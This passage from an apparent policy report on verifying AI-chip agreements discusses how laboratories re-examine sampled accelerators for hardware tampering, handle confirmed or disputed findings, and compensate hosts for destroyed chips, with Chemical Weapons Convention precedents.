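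Inspecting a guilty host's sample would also produce false alarms. If 1% of the fleet has been tampered with and the laboratory recognizes 90% of tampered chips, it should expect about three true alarms and three false ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to look again, and both sides should keep it confidential until they have done so.

### The second stage

A second stage could go as follows:

1. The laboratory stops work on the chip before removing another layer. Both sides receive the original images and exchange hashes of them.
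2. Analysts from both sides clean the surface and image the suspicious spot again, on a different microscope. The host can offer an explanation from its repair records or the list of revisions.
3. If the difference remains, the chip goes to a second laboratory along with several chips that raised no alarm. Its staff don't know which chip is under suspicion.
4. Inspectors draw more chips from the same lot to find out how far the tampering extends.

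Suppose the re-examination clears 99% of the genuine chips that raised an alarm and confirms 95% of the tampered ones. The chance that an honest host's sample still has an alarm then falls from 95% to about 3%, while the chance of catching a host with 1,000 tampered chips falls only from 93% to 92%. A second, equally accurate laboratory would cut the honest host's risk to about 0.03%.

These figures assume that errors at different stages are independent. If the manufacturer forgot to list a revision, both laboratories will see the same unexplained difference and raise the same false alarm. The second laboratory should therefore use its own software and get its layout and list of revisions directly from the manufacturer.

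Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two laboratories analyze samples sent off-site, which is a precedent for this stage. Technicians can't split a chip as they would a chemical sample, but the parties can keep evidence for a second laboratory. The most important piece is the die with the suspicious layer still exposed, but they should also keep the housing, the board and the copy of the permanent memory.

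Inspectors could draw one extra chip from each of the host's 100 lots as a reserve, leave it sealed, and return it if no dispute arises. If the factory altered a whole lot, the reserve chip will show the same change as the disputed chip. The reserve chip will be clean if the host altered only the disputed chip, but a clean reserve chip doesn't prove whether the host made the change.

For the same reason, a fresh sample with no tampered chips must not cancel a confirmed finding. Suppose ten chips in a lot of 1,000 have been tampered with and the laboratory has found one. If inspectors draw another 29 chips from the lot, there is about a 77% chance that they will miss all nine remaining tampered chips. Inspectors use the fresh sample to estimate how widespread the tampering is. If every chip in it has the same change, the factory is the likely source.

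### What follows a confirmed finding

A finding could count as confirmed when both laboratories see the same difference in the same place, no listed repair or revision explains it, and the custody record has no gaps. A technical panel chosen in advance should then decide whether the difference matters to the agreement, and the host shouldn't have a veto.

Under the zero-acceptance plan, the whole group fails if even one sampled chip shows tampering. The inspector stops accepting attestations from the group's chips, and the parties revoke those chips' keys. If the tampering could be part of an ongoing violation, the inspector may also want the machines switched off. Baker and colleagues describe such a pause as an emergency measure that could be very expensive for the host. The lot, hall and repair records can then show which other chips had the same exposure, and those chips should be sampled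 more heavily.

The images may not show who altered the chip. The host could be the victim of its own supplier, or of a foreign intelligence agency that intercepted a shipment. Excusing every host that claims this would destroy the deterrent, but punishing a genuine victim would discourage hosts from reporting tampering they discover. A reasonable compromise is to take the chips out of approved service whoever is to blame, and reserve the heaviest penalties for tampering that happened in the host's custody or that the host used. A host that reports a tampered chip before the draw should face no penalty if it hands the chip over.

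### What follows a disputed finding

The two laboratories may disagree, or the host may reject a finding that both accept. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, in increasing order of severity. The inspector can ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It can then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, such as by temporarily sampling more of its chips. If this doesn't settle the matter, the host could agree to show inspectors information it normally keeps confidential. A pause is also possible here.

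Each step needs a deadline, or a host could prolong a dispute while it uses the chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has ten days to respond when asked to clarify a possible violation. Ten days may be enough to produce repair records, but a second teardown will take much longer. Until that teardown is finished, the inspector should not rely on any attestation from the disputed lot.

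A host might also commit many small violations that each stay ambiguous. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the other parties could impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability. Past draws can help them decide when to do so. If an honest host has a 3% chance of an unresolved alarm in each of a year's four draws, the chance of three or more that year is about 1 in 10,000. Three in a year would be strong evidence of tampering or of a recurring laboratory error, so the parties should test the laboratory before they punish the host.

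### What follows a clean result

Both sides should sign a statement of what the laboratory did, including the number of chips, the layers and components that staff imaged, the reference they used and their score on the planted changes. "No tampering found in 298 chips" would be misleading if staff had imaged only the security module in 268 of them.

The parties should keep the remains and the images under joint lock for an agreed period, in case someone later discovers a new kind of Trojan. Analysts could then search the old images for it without destroying more chips. The next draw goes ahead on schedule.

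### Who pays for the destroyed chips

If the host bears the whole loss of the destroyed chips, it will push for small samples, and if the inspector pays, it has a reason to ask for fewer chips than it needs. A common fund that both sides pay into in proportion to their fleets reduces both problems. The fund would compensate the host for each clean chip but not for tampered ones. It should also pay the laboratory the same fee whatever the result, so that the laboratory has no financial interest in the verdict.

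Compensation should reflect the chip's age. A host paid the price of a new accelerator for a four-year-old one would profit from the inspection. The parties could use a fixed schedule, such as full price in the first year and a quarter less in each year after that.

Paying the host for destroyed chips may not be enough if export controls prevent it from buying replacements. In that case, the agreement could provide equivalent chips and an export license for them. These chips should come from a stock that both sides have guarded, because the host would have its own reason to fear tampering if they came from the inspector's suppliers.

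The inspector should pay for chips that it selects on a tip, at least when its tips keep proving wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. If a state abuses its right to demand a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council considers whether that state should bear some of the cost.
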